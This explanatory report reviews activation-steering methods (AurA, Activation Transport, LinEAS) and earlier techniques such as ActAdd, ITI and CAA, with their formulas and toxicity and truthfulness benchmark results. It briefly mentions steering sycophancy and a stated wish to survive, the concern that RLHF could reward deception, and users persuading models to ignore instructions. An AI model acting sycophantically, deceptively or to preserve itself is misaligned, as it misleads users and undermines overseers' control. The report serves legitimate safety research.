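# Pau Rodríguez's activation-steering research as an AI safety tool: what it offers and what it lacks

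## What is activation steering, and why does Rodríguez's team propose it?

Activation steering changes the behaviour of a generative AI model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, without retraining it, by altering the numbers the model computes while it runs. Researchers use it to make language models less abusive or more truthful, or to push an image generator towards a chosen style. Some call the field activation engineering or representation engineering.

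Pau Rodríguez has been a research scientist at Apple since November 2022 and an adjunct professor at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona since May 2020, according to the CV he publishes under the name Rodríguez López. He is the last author of *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024), which introduced AurA, a method against toxic language. He is also the first author of *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024), which presents Activation Transport (AcT). He and Xavier Suau contributed equally to AcT, according to a note in the conference version (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025), and to LinEAS, the subject of *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025).

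### Layers, activations and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the list, does a calculation and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for each possible next token. Engineers call this list the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters, it holds 1,600 numbers per token. Inside a layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. An activation is any number that these parts compute for a given input. The weights are the numbers that training fixes in advance, and they determine how the model turns one set of activations into the next.

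Developers first train a model on a very large body of text and then usually fine-tune it, changing its weights by training it further on new data. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training rewards the first model for answers the second model scores highly.

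To steer a model, researchers first collect a source set of texts that show the behaviour they want less of and a target set that shows what they want instead. Apple's *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, a plain-language companion to the AcT paper, illustrates this with impolite and polite language. Researchers then run both sets through the model, record the activations, and work out a change that moves the source activations towards the target activations. They apply that change whenever the model generates text. The approach relies on an empirical observation, summarised in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), that many recognisable properties, including truthfulness, refusal and sentiment, correspond to directions in the space of activations. A push along the right direction should therefore change the property.

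### ActAdd, ITI and CAA

Three earlier methods recur in the Apple papers as points of comparison. The simplest is activation addition, or ActAdd, from Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. It needs only two prompts, for example "Love" and "Hate". The researchers run each prompt through the model, record the residual stream at one chosen layer, and subtract the second record from the first. To steer, they multiply the difference by a coefficient and add it to the residual stream as the model reads the user's prompt:

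h ← h + c (h₊ − h₋)

Here h is the activation vector entering the chosen layer, h₊ and h₋ are the recorded vectors for the two prompts, and c sets the strength. The addition changes activations at only some token positions. The method requires no training, but users still have to search for a good layer and value of c. With a wedding vector added at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it.

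Inference-time intervention (ITI) needs more data and changes a different part of the model, the outputs of its attention heads. Li, Patel and colleagues introduced it in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) to make models' answers more truthful. They had noticed that a simple classifier reading the activations of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than the model itself gave a true answer on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They rearranged TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each labelled true or false, and trained a classifier, or "probe", on the output of every attention head. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. ITI selects the heads with the most accurate probes and adds α·σ·θ to the output of each for every token the model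 generates. The vector θ is the truthful direction for that head, σ is how widely activations normally spread along it, and α is the strength of the intervention.

The two natural choices for θ are the direction the probe learned and the direction from the average "false" activation to the average "true" one. The Apple papers call the first ITI-c and use it in their comparisons. Li and colleagues also found that choosing α involves a trade-off between truthfulness and usefulness, since a model that answers "I have no comment" to everything is never untruthful but isn't very useful.

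Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is closer to ActAdd. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, objected that a vector from a single pair of prompts is noisy and does not work consistently across behaviours, so they averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of the same two-option question with a different answer letter at the end, one letter standing for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. Because only the letter differs, most of what is irrelevant in the question cancels out. The steering vector is the mean difference in the residual stream at the answer letter:

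v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)]

where D is the set of pairs, p the question, c₊ and c₋ the two letters, and a the activations at one layer. The researchers add v, times a positive or negative multiplier, at that layer and at every token position after the user's prompt. They tried all layers and found layer 13 or its neighbours best in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The behaviours they steered included sycophancy, refusal and a stated wish to survive. Large multipliers made the text worse, so they kept to a narrow range.

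All three methods add a fixed quantity to the activations, regardless of their current values. Rodríguez and colleagues object in the AcT paper that a constant shift can push activations outside their range during training, with unpredictable effects on the model's output, and that the strength setting has no natural upper limit. AurA instead scales activations down, while LinEAS and the main form of AcT rescale and shift them.

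### Measuring toxicity and lost ability

To test whether steering has made a model less toxic, researchers use a program to judge thousands of generated texts. Much of the field uses the Perspective API, a Google service that scores texts from 0 to 1. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large language model, describes the score as the probability that people would find a text rude, disrespectful or likely to drive them out of a conversation. Because Google could change or withdraw the service, Suau and colleagues replaced Perspective with an openly available classifier built on the language model RoBERTa, and the AcT and LinEAS papers also used that classifier. Its agreement with Perspective is 0.66 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good but leaves a fair number of disputed texts. Measured toxicity rates also depend heavily on the judge. In the AcT experiments, the classifier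 flagged about 4% of continuations from the unmodified Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, while a language model acting as judge flagged about 13%.

The prompts come from two collections. One is RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), which Gehman and colleagues published in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). It holds about 100,000 sentence openings from real text for the model to continue. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) reports that about 22,000 of them have higher toxicity scores, but harmless-looking openings can also lead to toxic continuations. The AurA paper uses a sample of 5,000 prompts, follows the original protocol of 25 completions per prompt, and reports an aggregate score. The AcT and LinEAS papers use 1,000 prompts and report the percentage of continuations that the classifier flags, so their figures are not directly comparable with AurA's. *TriEval* (2026) points out that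 RTP covers only toxicity and dates from an older generation of models.

The second collection, Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), has 2,546 prompts written to draw toxic answers out of a model. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) tested seven models on it, and Zephyr-7B's toxicity score was more than twice that of Llama2-7B-Chat. TET is a much harder test than RTP. In the LinEAS experiments, the unmodified Qwen-7B gave toxic text for about 4% of RTP prompts and 25% of TET prompts.

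A model that produces gibberish can also get a low toxicity score, so the papers check whether the steered model still works. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 14 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely ones. The AcT and LinEAS papers compute perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, and a rise after steering is a sign that the model has become worse at ordinary prose. The AcT paper also uses a separate model, Mistral-7B, to score the text that the steered model writes.

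The other standard check is MMLU, a test by Hendrycks and colleagues with 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The model sees five solved examples and then picks one of four options, so guessing would score 25% (the format is illustrated in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, 2026). *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses an item-by-item statistical analysis to dispute the common view that the total score measures general ability, and cites an earlier judgement by Wang and colleagues that the test depends mostly on knowledge. A steered model with an unchanged MMLU score has probably kept its factual knowledge, but it may have lost some of its ability to reason or hold a long conversation. For AurA, Suau and colleagues used five other question sets, mainly on common sense.

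### The case against relying on fine-tuning

In the Apple papers, Rodríguez and colleagues first argue that fine-tuning takes computing power and memory, which become harder to supply as the number of parameters grows. The LinEAS paper adds that there could be endless combinations of steering goals, some specific to a single user and device, which is too many to run a training job for each. In its experiments, fitting took 4 seconds for ITI-c, 16 for the linear form of AcT and 564 for LinEAS, against 5,940 seconds (99 minutes) for a fine-tuning baseline modelled on RLHF. Panickssery and colleagues report a smaller gap for CAA, which took under five minutes on one graphics processor, against ten minutes on two for fine-tuning. These are small models, and any company that deploys one could easily manage an hour and a half of training. The saving matters more for very large models, or where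 the same model needs hundreds of separate adjustments.

Another argument for steering is that it needs little data. Fine-tuning needs examples of good behaviour, which someone must gather, and RLHF also needs people's judgements. AurA used 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences, AcT needs a few hundred, and LinEAS used 32 of each. Nobody has to rank the sentences or pair each toxic comment with a polite version, as a method like CAA would require. Rodríguez had worked on learning from scarce data in Montreal before he joined Apple, so the emphasis is not surprising. However, other steering methods also work with small data sets. Li and colleagues could find truthful directions with as few as 40 samples, and ActAdd needs two prompts. Fine-tuning does not always need more sentences than steering, either. The fine-tuning baseline in the LinEAS paper learned from the same small set, but only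 because the researchers let it train against the classifier that later scored the test. Such a classifier exists for toxicity but not for many other behaviours.

Fine-tuning can also do harm because it changes weights that the model uses for everything. A model fine-tuned to be polite, for example, may become worse at answering questions. Steering changes fewer numbers and leaves the rest of the model alone, so there is reason to expect less damage, although ITI and CAA have also shown side effects at high strength.

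In the AurA paper, Suau and colleagues also argue that a fine-tuned model "can only fit a single set of safety guidelines", whereas communities differ in what they find acceptable. With steering, a developer can keep one base model and adjust it differently for different users. This is a good argument against retraining all the weights, but a weaker one against adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train separately and can swap in and out. The fine-tuning baseline in the LinEAS paper was itself an adapter.

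Once the researchers have worked out the change, running the steered model takes little or no extra computation. Developers can merge AurA and the linear form of AcT into the existing weights, after which the model runs without any extra steps. Apple's article describes steering as leaving the parameters untouched, but also mentions this merging. Both descriptions are fair, since a developer can either alter the activations during use or rescale the weights once to the same effect.

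Prompting takes even less work, but the papers describe two weaknesses. Users can persuade a model to ignore its instructions, and image generators often draw what a prompt tells them to leave out. Li and colleagues had a different concern, that RLHF might reward deception because it trains a model to please its judges.

The papers present activation steering as a complement to other methods rather than a replacement for fine-tuning, although Apple comes close to proposing a replacement when its article promises control "without the limitations of RLHF and fine-tuning". Suau and colleagues write that AurA complements existing work, and they test it together with prompt instructions on an instruction-tuned model. They also warn that it is no reason to neglect clean training data. Rodríguez and colleagues repeat the warning for AcT and extend it to other alignment work during pre-training.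 Earlier steering researchers took much the same view. Li and colleagues thought ITI was far from sufficient by itself for truthful answers, and Panickssery and colleagues applied CAA to models that had already been through RLHF. When Panickssery's team also fine-tuned the model on a behaviour before steering it, CAA moved the behaviour further in both directions for three of the seven behaviours they tried, and steering towards more refusal produced less of it.

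Steering is an alternative to fine-tuning for a narrow job, such as making an existing model less toxic. The AurA and AcT papers propose it as an addition to fine-tuning for the broader work of making a model follow instructions and behave acceptably across everything people ask of it.

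## How do AurA, AcT and LinEAS change a model's activations?

AurA, AcT and LinEAS rescale or shift activations, and differ mainly in how they calculate the size of each change. AurA measures how well each neuron detects toxic text. AcT compares each activation's values on the source set with its values on the target set, one layer at a time. LinEAS makes the same comparison but fits all the layers together.

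### AurA

In 2022 Suau and two colleagues showed that some neurons respond strongly to one concept, and that forcing these "expert neurons" to a high value makes the model write about that concept. AurA is meant to do the reverse, weakening the neurons that respond to toxicity so that the model writes less toxic text. A neuron here is a single output of a linear layer outside the attention heads, read before the non-linear function that follows it. To find the neurons that respond to toxicity, Suau and colleagues ran 2,500 Wikipedia comments through the model. The comments came from Jigsaw, a public data set that labels each one as toxic or not. For each comment, they recorded the highest value that each neuron reached on any token.

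They then treated each neuron as a toxicity detector and scored it by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence produces a higher value in the neuron than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 even when harmless sentences outnumber toxic ones by four to one, as they do here. The researchers preferred AUROC to the measure they had used in 2022 because this baseline doesn't change with the imbalance.

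In MPT-7B, an open model, the researchers reduced toxicity slightly by setting a small number of the neurons that best detect toxic text to zero. When they zeroed more than about 2,000, both perplexity and toxicity rose. They conjecture that fixing a neuron's value removes other information that it carries and that later layers need. Halving the neurons' outputs worked better. They could halve about 4,000 neurons without much harm, and the best setting cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3 while raising perplexity by 0.92. Halving randomly chosen neurons raised perplexity but left toxicity almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the selected neurons help to produce toxic text and don't merely respond to it.

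Zeroing failed on some models, but on Llama 2 and Mistral-7B it reduced toxicity more than AurA did, with a similar increase in perplexity. The right number of neurons to zero differs between models, so someone has to search for it, and a bad choice can ruin the model. Halving adds a second setting to search for, the scaling factor.

AurA gets rid of both settings by computing a separate factor for each neuron from its AUROC:

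α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5) if AUROC > 0.5, and α = 1 otherwise

AurA multiplies the neuron's output z by α. If a neuron has an AUROC of 0.8, α is 1 − 2(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.4, and an output of 5 becomes 2. A weak detector with an AUROC of 0.55 keeps 90% of its output, and a perfect detector's output becomes 0. Negative outputs also move towards zero, so −5 becomes −2.

AurA dampens only neurons whose values tend to be higher on toxic text. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.2 separates toxic from non-toxic sentences as well as one with 0.8, because its values are reliably lower on toxic text, but AurA doesn't change it. AurA also doesn't strengthen neurons that respond to civil language.

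A developer can easily merge AurA into the model's weights. A linear layer computes z = Wx + b, where x is its input, W a table of weights and b a list of constants. Multiplying row m of W and entry m of b by α scales neuron m by α. But AurA has no strength setting, so a developer who wants half the effect has no standard way to get it.

### Linear-AcT

AurA's factor depends on how well a neuron separates toxic from harmless text, but not on how far apart its values are on the two kinds of text. AcT uses the values themselves. It borrows from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. For a single activation, the best solution moves a value at the 90th percentile of the source distribution to the 90th percentile of the target distribution, and does the same for every other percentile. Storing this rule for millions of activations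 would take too much memory, so Rodríguez and colleagues approximate it with a straight line.

They begin by reducing each sentence to one number per activation, its average over the sentence's tokens. They sort the n source values and the n target values, pair the lowest with the lowest and the highest with the highest, and fit

T(a) = ωa + β

by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The sorting creates the pairs. The solution is

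ω = Σ (a₍ᵢ₎ − mₐ)(b₍ᵢ₎ − m_b) / Σ (a₍ᵢ₎ − mₐ)²

β = m_b − ωmₐ

where a₍ᵢ₎ and b₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th values in the sorted source and target lists, and mₐ and m_b are the two averages.

For example, if the source values are 2, 4 and 6 and the target values are 1, 2 and 3, the averages are 4 and 2. The source values differ from their average by −2, 0 and 2, and the target values differ from theirs by −1, 0 and 1. The top of the fraction is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 and the bottom is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, so ω = 0.5 and β = 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. The map sends 2 to 1, 4 to 2 and 6 to 3, which matches the target values exactly. Mean-AcT, which only shifts values, subtracts 2 from each, so it sends 2 to 0 and 6 to 4, both outside the target range of 1 to 3. A shift can correct the average but not the spread, and the researchers found that the spreads of Gemma2-2B's activations differed between toxic and non-toxic sentences.

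The preprint's formula for ω contains a misprint. Its denominator has the squared target deviations, but least squares requires the squared source deviations. In the example, the misprinted formula would give ω = 4/2 = 2, and the map would double the spread instead of halving it. The conference version has the correct denominator.

Linear-AcT also has a strength setting, λ:

T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λ(ωa + β)

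At λ = 0 the activation stays as it is, and at λ = 1 it moves to its fitted value. At λ = 0.5 it moves halfway, so the 6 in the example becomes 4.5. The scale naturally ends at 1, because higher values push the activation past its fitted value. ITI's scale has no such end point. In the same experiments, its best strength for reducing toxicity was 8 on Gemma2-2B and 3 on Llama3-8B, and its best strength for truthfulness was 2 on both.

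When the aim is to remove a behaviour, the researchers also limit the change to values between the lowest and highest source values in their sample, because a few hundred sentences give little evidence about values further out. With the numbers above, 6 becomes 3 but 7 stays at 7. This jump is odd, but the limit is cautious, and perplexity on Gemma2-2B rose more without it. The range comes from sentence averages, which vary less than the values for single tokens, so more activations probably fall outside it in use than in the sample. When the aim is to add a concept, the researchers drop the limit.

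The claim that Linear-AcT adds no computation holds only without this range limit and with λ fixed. In that case, ωa + β can be merged into the preceding linear layer's weights, much as AurA's factor can. Checking whether a value lies within a range is not a linear operation, so it can't be merged in the same way. The version used against toxicity therefore needs a small extra step during generation, as does any version with an adjustable λ. The extra memory is also small. For the layers the researchers changed in Gemma2-2B, the multipliers and shifts take up 0.91 megabytes, and the range limits take up another 0.91 megabytes.

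Averaging activations over tokens was a compromise between reducing toxicity and preserving MMLU accuracy. When Rodríguez and colleagues tried alternatives in Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B, using the last token gave the lowest toxicity (0.47%, compared with 0.70% for the average) but lower MMLU accuracy (48.5%, compared with 51.9%).

The researchers fit the maps one layer at a time, from first to last. After fitting each layer, they run the sentences through the model again with the fitted maps in place and use the resulting activations to fit the next layer, because a change early in the model alters everything after it. The measured benefit is small. On Gemma2-2B's normalisation layers, fitting in order reduced toxicity to 0.56%, compared with 0.65% for fitting all layers at once, and results varied by about 0.2 points between runs.

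### One formula for six methods

The AcT paper writes the earlier steering methods in the same form, ωa + β. The table gives its versions of the methods in this report.

| Method | Multiplier ω | Shift β | Strength | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | 1 | difference between two prompts | λ multiplies β | a layer found by search |
| CAA | 1 | m_b − mₐ | λ multiplies β | a layer found by search |
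| ITI-c | 1 | direction from a classifier | λ multiplies β | attention heads found by search |
| AurA | 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5) | 0 | none | neurons with AUROC above 0.5 |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | m_b − mₐ | λ from 0 to 1 | all activations in the chosen layers |
| Linear-AcT | from least squares | from least squares | λ from 0 to 1 | all activations in the chosen layers |

This is correct as algebra, and it is useful because it shows that ActAdd, CAA and ITI can only shift a distribution, AurA can only rescale it, and Linear-AcT can do both.

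Rodríguez and colleagues describe the earlier methods as special cases of Linear-AcT. Strictly, they are special cases of a linear map. Linear-AcT is the linear map that best matches the sorted source activations to the sorted target activations, and AurA is not fitted to match them. Suppose a neuron outputs 10, 11 and 12 on toxic sentences and 7, 8 and 9 on harmless ones. Its AUROC is 1, so AurA sets it to zero, far from any value it takes on harmless text. Linear-AcT subtracts 3, which reproduces the harmless values exactly.

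The difference in how λ works is also smaller than it looks in the table. If ω is 1, (1 − λ)a + λ(a + β) simplifies to a + λβ, so Mean-AcT and CAA use the same formula. At λ = 1 CAA also shifts the average of its examples all the way to the target. λ = 1 has a meaning when β is measured in the activation's own units, which ITI-c's classifier direction doesn't provide. The shared formula doesn't show which method steers best. That depends on which layers and tokens a method changes and on the examples used to compute its parameters, and only experiments can settle it.

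### LinEAS

LinEAS keeps Linear-AcT's map, with one multiplier and one shift per activation, but finds their values differently. It addresses the overcorrection that can occur when researchers fit each layer separately on the unmodified model. Suppose a model has two layers, and the second copies an activation from the first. If that activation averages 5 on toxic text and 3 on harmless text, fitting each layer separately will subtract 2 in both. With both changes active, the first layer lowers the toxic-text average to 3 and the second lowers it again to 1, below the target of 3.

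AcT avoids this double correction by fitting the maps in order, so when the researchers fit the second layer's map, there is nothing left to correct. But each map is still fixed before they can see its effect on later layers. A linear map rarely matches two distributions perfectly, and a small mismatch in an early layer may grow as later layers process it. Later maps can only try to correct it. In the LinEAS paper, Rodríguez and colleagues say this is why earlier methods do worse on text they were not fitted to.

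Their solution is to place a map after each of the chosen layers, keep the model's own weights frozen, and train all the maps together. They need a single measure of how far the steered source activations are from the target activations, and they build it from one-dimensional Wasserstein distances. A Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. For two equal-sized lists of numbers, the squared version they use is the average squared gap after sorting:

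W² = (1/n) Σ (a₍ᵢ₎ − b₍ᵢ₎)²

For the source values 2, 4, 6 and the target values 1, 2, 3, the gaps are 1, 2 and 3, so W² is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. A mean shift reduces W² to about 0.7, and Linear-AcT's map reduces it to 0. LinEAS computes W² for every activation in every chosen layer and adds up the results.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which restates the method, reports that comparing one activation at a time and summing the differences gave a more reliable measure and better steering than comparing whole layers at once. The whole-layer comparison used Sinkhorn divergences, a standard way of comparing distributions in many dimensions. The result is not surprising, because 32 sentences are few for comparing distributions over thousands of activations per layer.

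Training then works much like ordinary neural-network training, except that only the multipliers and shifts change. The researchers run the target sentences through the unmodified model once and store the activations. At each step they run the source sentences through the steered model, compute the total distance, and use gradient descent to adjust every map slightly to reduce it. The adjustment to an early map depends on its effects on all later layers, so training can make the match slightly worse in one layer to improve it in several others. The paper uses 1,000 steps, so fitting takes minutes rather than seconds. Fewer steps may be enough for some tasks. In the notes to the code published with *LinEAS*, Rodriguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) report good results for most image-generation settings after 50 steps at a higher learning rate.

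Joint training also makes it possible to decide which activations to leave alone. The researchers can add a penalty to the total distance:

γ Σ (|ω − 1| + |β|)

The sum runs over all activations, and γ sets the penalty's weight. An activation with ω = 1 and β = 0 passes through unchanged and adds nothing to the penalty. After each gradient step, the training procedure moves every multiplier towards 1 and every shift towards 0 by a fixed amount, stopping at 1 or 0 if the remaining distance is smaller than that amount. If the amount is 0.01, a multiplier of 1.004 becomes 1, while 1.05 becomes 1.04. An activation stays changed only if the change reduces the distance enough to outweigh the penalty. A second term treats each layer's multipliers as one group and its shifts as another, and can reset all the multipliers in a group to 1 or all the shifts to 0 at once.

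The researchers left the penalty out of their main toxicity comparison. In a separate test on Qwen-7B, the penalty let them change only about 1% of the activations and still get the same reduction in toxicity, and perplexity and MMLU accuracy improved slightly. When they used the group penalty on Gemma2-2B to add concepts such as night or football, training selected the same few layers for every concept. These results suggest that most of the changes LinEAS makes without a penalty are unnecessary, at least for these tasks.

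### What the methods take for granted

All three methods look at each activation separately. For example, two activations might each be 1 half the time and −1 half the time in both harmless and toxic text, but always be equal in harmless text and opposite in toxic text. AurA would then give both an AUROC of 0.5, Linear-AcT would make no change, and the Wasserstein distances in LinEAS would be zero, even though the pair together identifies toxic text perfectly. A later layer may combine the two into a single activation that does differ between harmless and toxic text, and the methods can then act on that one. LinEAS can also adjust the earlier pair in response, but its loss still compares one activation at a time.

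They also assume that a linear change is enough. A linear map can shift, stretch or squeeze a distribution, but it cannot split one cluster of values into two. Rodríguez and colleagues defend this choice because most activations they examined form a single cluster. AurA makes a stronger assumption, since it can only shrink values towards zero, whether or not zero is a normal value for the neuron. The AcT paper describes linearity and independence as simplifications that save computing power and memory, and leaves non-linear maps and joint distributions to future work.

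The methods depend above all on the example sentences. The maps reproduce whatever differs between the source and target sets, whether or not it is related to toxicity. If the toxic comments are also shorter, or mention certain groups of people more often, the maps will also change activations that respond to length or to those groups. Wikipedia comments also contain only some kinds of abuse. More sentences of the same kind would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't correct either problem.

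## How well do they work against other steering methods and fine-tuning?

AurA, AcT and LinEAS all make small open language models much less toxic, and in the Apple team's own tests AcT and LinEAS usually match or beat earlier steering methods. But the lead is often small, and it can disappear when researchers tune the older method properly or give it more example sentences. Reinforcement learning with the toxicity classifier as the reward beats LinEAS on the harder prompts.

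### AurA on seven models

In 2024 Suau and colleagues tested AurA on seven open models, from GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) to Falcon-40B (40 billion). The toxicity score on RTP fell for every model, by a factor of 1.3 on GPT-2-XL and 2.2 on Mistral-7B, the best result. Larger models did not benefit more. The factor was 2.1 on Falcon-7B but 1.6 on Falcon-40B, and 1.8 on MPT-7B but 1.6 on MPT-30B. On HONEST, a simpler test of how often a model completes a sentence with a hurtful word, scores fell by factors of 1.2 to 1.6.

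Human annotators found continuations from the AurA models about half as toxic on average as those from the original models, which suggests that the drop isn't just an artifact of the classifier.

Most of AurA's improvement came on harmless-looking openings, where Falcon-7B's score fell by a factor of 3.3. On toxic openings, its score fell by a factor of only 1.4, and no model's fell by more than 1.5.

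The paper compares AurA directly with few other methods. On GPT-2-XL, AurA reduced toxicity slightly more than DExperts did, by a factor of 1.3 against 1.2. DExperts also needs more memory and computation, because it uses two extra fine-tuned models to influence each word. Zeroing a well-chosen number of neurons reduced toxicity by a factor of 3.7 on Mistral-7B and 2.9 on Llama 2, compared with 2.2 and 1.7 for AurA.

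Suau and colleagues also combined AurA with prompting on Falcon-7B-instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. Prompts asking for good behaviour reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.28 on average, and adding AurA increased the reduction to a factor of 2.35. AurA therefore contributed a further factor of about 1.8, close to its effect on most of the other models. Prompts asking for toxic text raised toxicity by a factor of 1.58 on average. With AurA, the model given those prompts was on average 1.24 times less toxic than the original model with no prompt.

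### AcT against ITI, AurA and ActAdd

In 2024, Rodríguez and colleagues compared AcT with three other methods on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B. They tried several types of layer for each method and, where a method had a strength setting, picked the strength that gave the least toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 1. The table gives the percentages of continuations of RTP prompts that the RoBERTa classifier and a language model judge each flagged as toxic.

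| Method | Gemma2-2B, classifier | Gemma2-2B, judge | Llama3-8B, classifier | Llama3-8B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 4.17 | 13.42 | 5.80 | 15.00 |
| ActAdd | 3.96 | 13.43 | 5.57 | 15.73 |
| AurA | 2.12 | 9.04 | 1.90 | 8.12 |
| ITI-c | 0.74 | 5.36 | 1.60 | 6.53 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54 | 4.10 | 1.38 | 5.60 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56 | 4.14 | 1.35 | 6.68 |

Both forms of AcT clearly beat AurA and ActAdd, but their lead over ITI-c is much less certain. On Gemma2-2B, the classifier flagged more texts for ITI-c than for Linear-AcT, but the difference was under two per thousand, and results varied by about that much between runs. On Llama3-8B, the judge rated Linear-AcT slightly worse than ITI-c. The size of the improvement also depends on the measure used, since Linear-AcT reduced Gemma2-2B's toxicity by a factor of 7.5 according to the classifier but only 3.2 according to the judge.

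Mean-AcT did as well as Linear-AcT, so for toxicity Linear-AcT's rescaling adds nothing over a plain shift. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), who have no ties to Apple, found much the same in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*. They ran both versions on the same two models and averaged over ten runs. When they fitted the maps in order from first layer to last, Mean-AcT left 0.68% of Gemma2-2B's continuations toxic and Linear-AcT left 1.00%. On Llama3-8B the figures were 1.21% and 1.68%. Mean-AcT did considerably worse when they fitted all layers at once, leaving 1.12% of continuations toxic on Gemma2-2B and 1.78% on Llama3-8B.

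In these runs Linear-AcT did slightly worse than the 0.74% and 1.60% listed for ITI-c. However, Nguyen and colleagues probably copied their ITI-c, AurA and ActAdd figures from the AcT paper, which gives identical ones. Their own method, which adds two correction terms to Mean-AcT, reached 0.51% and 0.72%.

### Truthfulness, concepts and images

Linear-AcT did better on TruthfulQA, the truthfulness test. In the stricter multiple-choice version, a model scores a point only if it gives the highest probability to the one answer marked as correct. Linear-AcT raised accuracy from 21.1% to 26.0% on Gemma2-2B and from 25.5% to 33.2% on Llama3-8B. ITI-c, which Li and colleagues designed for truthfulness, reached 24.5% and 30.1%. AurA made almost no difference. Mean-AcT came within a point of Linear-AcT on both models, so here too most of the gain came from the shift. The best steered model still got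 two thirds of the questions wrong.

Rodríguez and colleagues then tried adding a concept instead of removing one. For each of seven concepts, they collected 700 sentences with it and 700 without it, fitted the maps, and generated 500 sentences from Gemma2-2B at each strength. With Linear-AcT at λ = 1, the median share of sentences that contained the concept was 0.87, according to a language-model judge. ITI-c did about as well, with similar perplexity, but at a strength of about 5. Its best strength against toxicity on the same model was 8. Mean-AcT peaked at a strength of about 2.5.

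Linear-AcT's main practical advantage is therefore that λ = 1 was its best setting in all these tests. A developer steering towards something new can start there, while someone using ITI-c has to search for a good setting again.

Linear-AcT also works on image generators. At full strength on Stable Diffusion XL, it raised the share of images in a requested style from about 12% to about 95%, while the images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. It also removed objects that the generators drew despite instructions to leave them out, such as a pink elephant. ITI-c could add styles once tuned, but it removed unwanted objects only at strengths that destroyed the rest of the picture. In the LinEAS paper, ten people chose between images steered by ITI-c, Linear-AcT and LinEAS, and preferred LinEAS 63% of the time. The images covered 100 combinations of prompt and style, and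 all came from DMD2, a fast image generator.

### LinEAS with 32 examples

The main LinEAS test measures how well steering works with only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences as data. The figures come from the first preprint, published in early 2025. Each cell gives the percentage of toxic continuations on RTP, then on the harder TET prompts.

| Method | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen-7B |
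|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.00 / 23.09 | 4.00 / 13.39 | 4.30 / 18.62 | 3.92 / 25.16 |
| CAA, middle layer | 2.86 / 23.33 | 4.93 / 14.04 | 4.72 / 19.07 | 4.00 / 22.32 |
| CAA, all layers | 1.15 / 5.77 | 0.80 / 2.44 | 0.07 / 0.33 | 1.20 / 9.25 |
| ITI-c | 1.87 / 18.16 | 1.17 / 7.15 | 2.83 / 15.18 | 2.97 / 20.68 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.50 / 13.88 | 1.60 / 7.76 | 2.23 / 11.08 | 2.25 / 16.04 |
| LinEAS | 1.07 / 12.70 | 0.73 / 4.02 | 2.30 / 12.09 | 1.88 / 15.39 |
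| Reinforcement learning | 1.07 / 7.94 | 0.83 / 3.47 | 1.97 / 5.07 | 1.30 / 6.59 |

CAA in all layers broke the models, so its low figures don't count as successes. On Gemma2-2B and DeepSeek-7B, for example, MMLU accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. CAA in the middle layer did little or nothing.

LinEAS beat ITI-c on both sets of prompts for all four models, and beat Linear-AcT on three. Linear-AcT was slightly ahead on the fourth, DeepSeek-7B. LinEAS's clearest win over Linear-AcT was on Gemma2-2B, where it left about half as much toxic text on TET. On Qwen-7B, its lead on TET was 0.65 points, less than the variation between runs.

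### Is LinEAS on par with fine-tuning?

Rodríguez and colleagues describe LinEAS in the preprint's abstract as "performing on par with far more involved finetuning approaches". Their evidence is the comparison with the reinforcement-learning baseline in the last row, an adapter they trained against the same classifier that the test uses.

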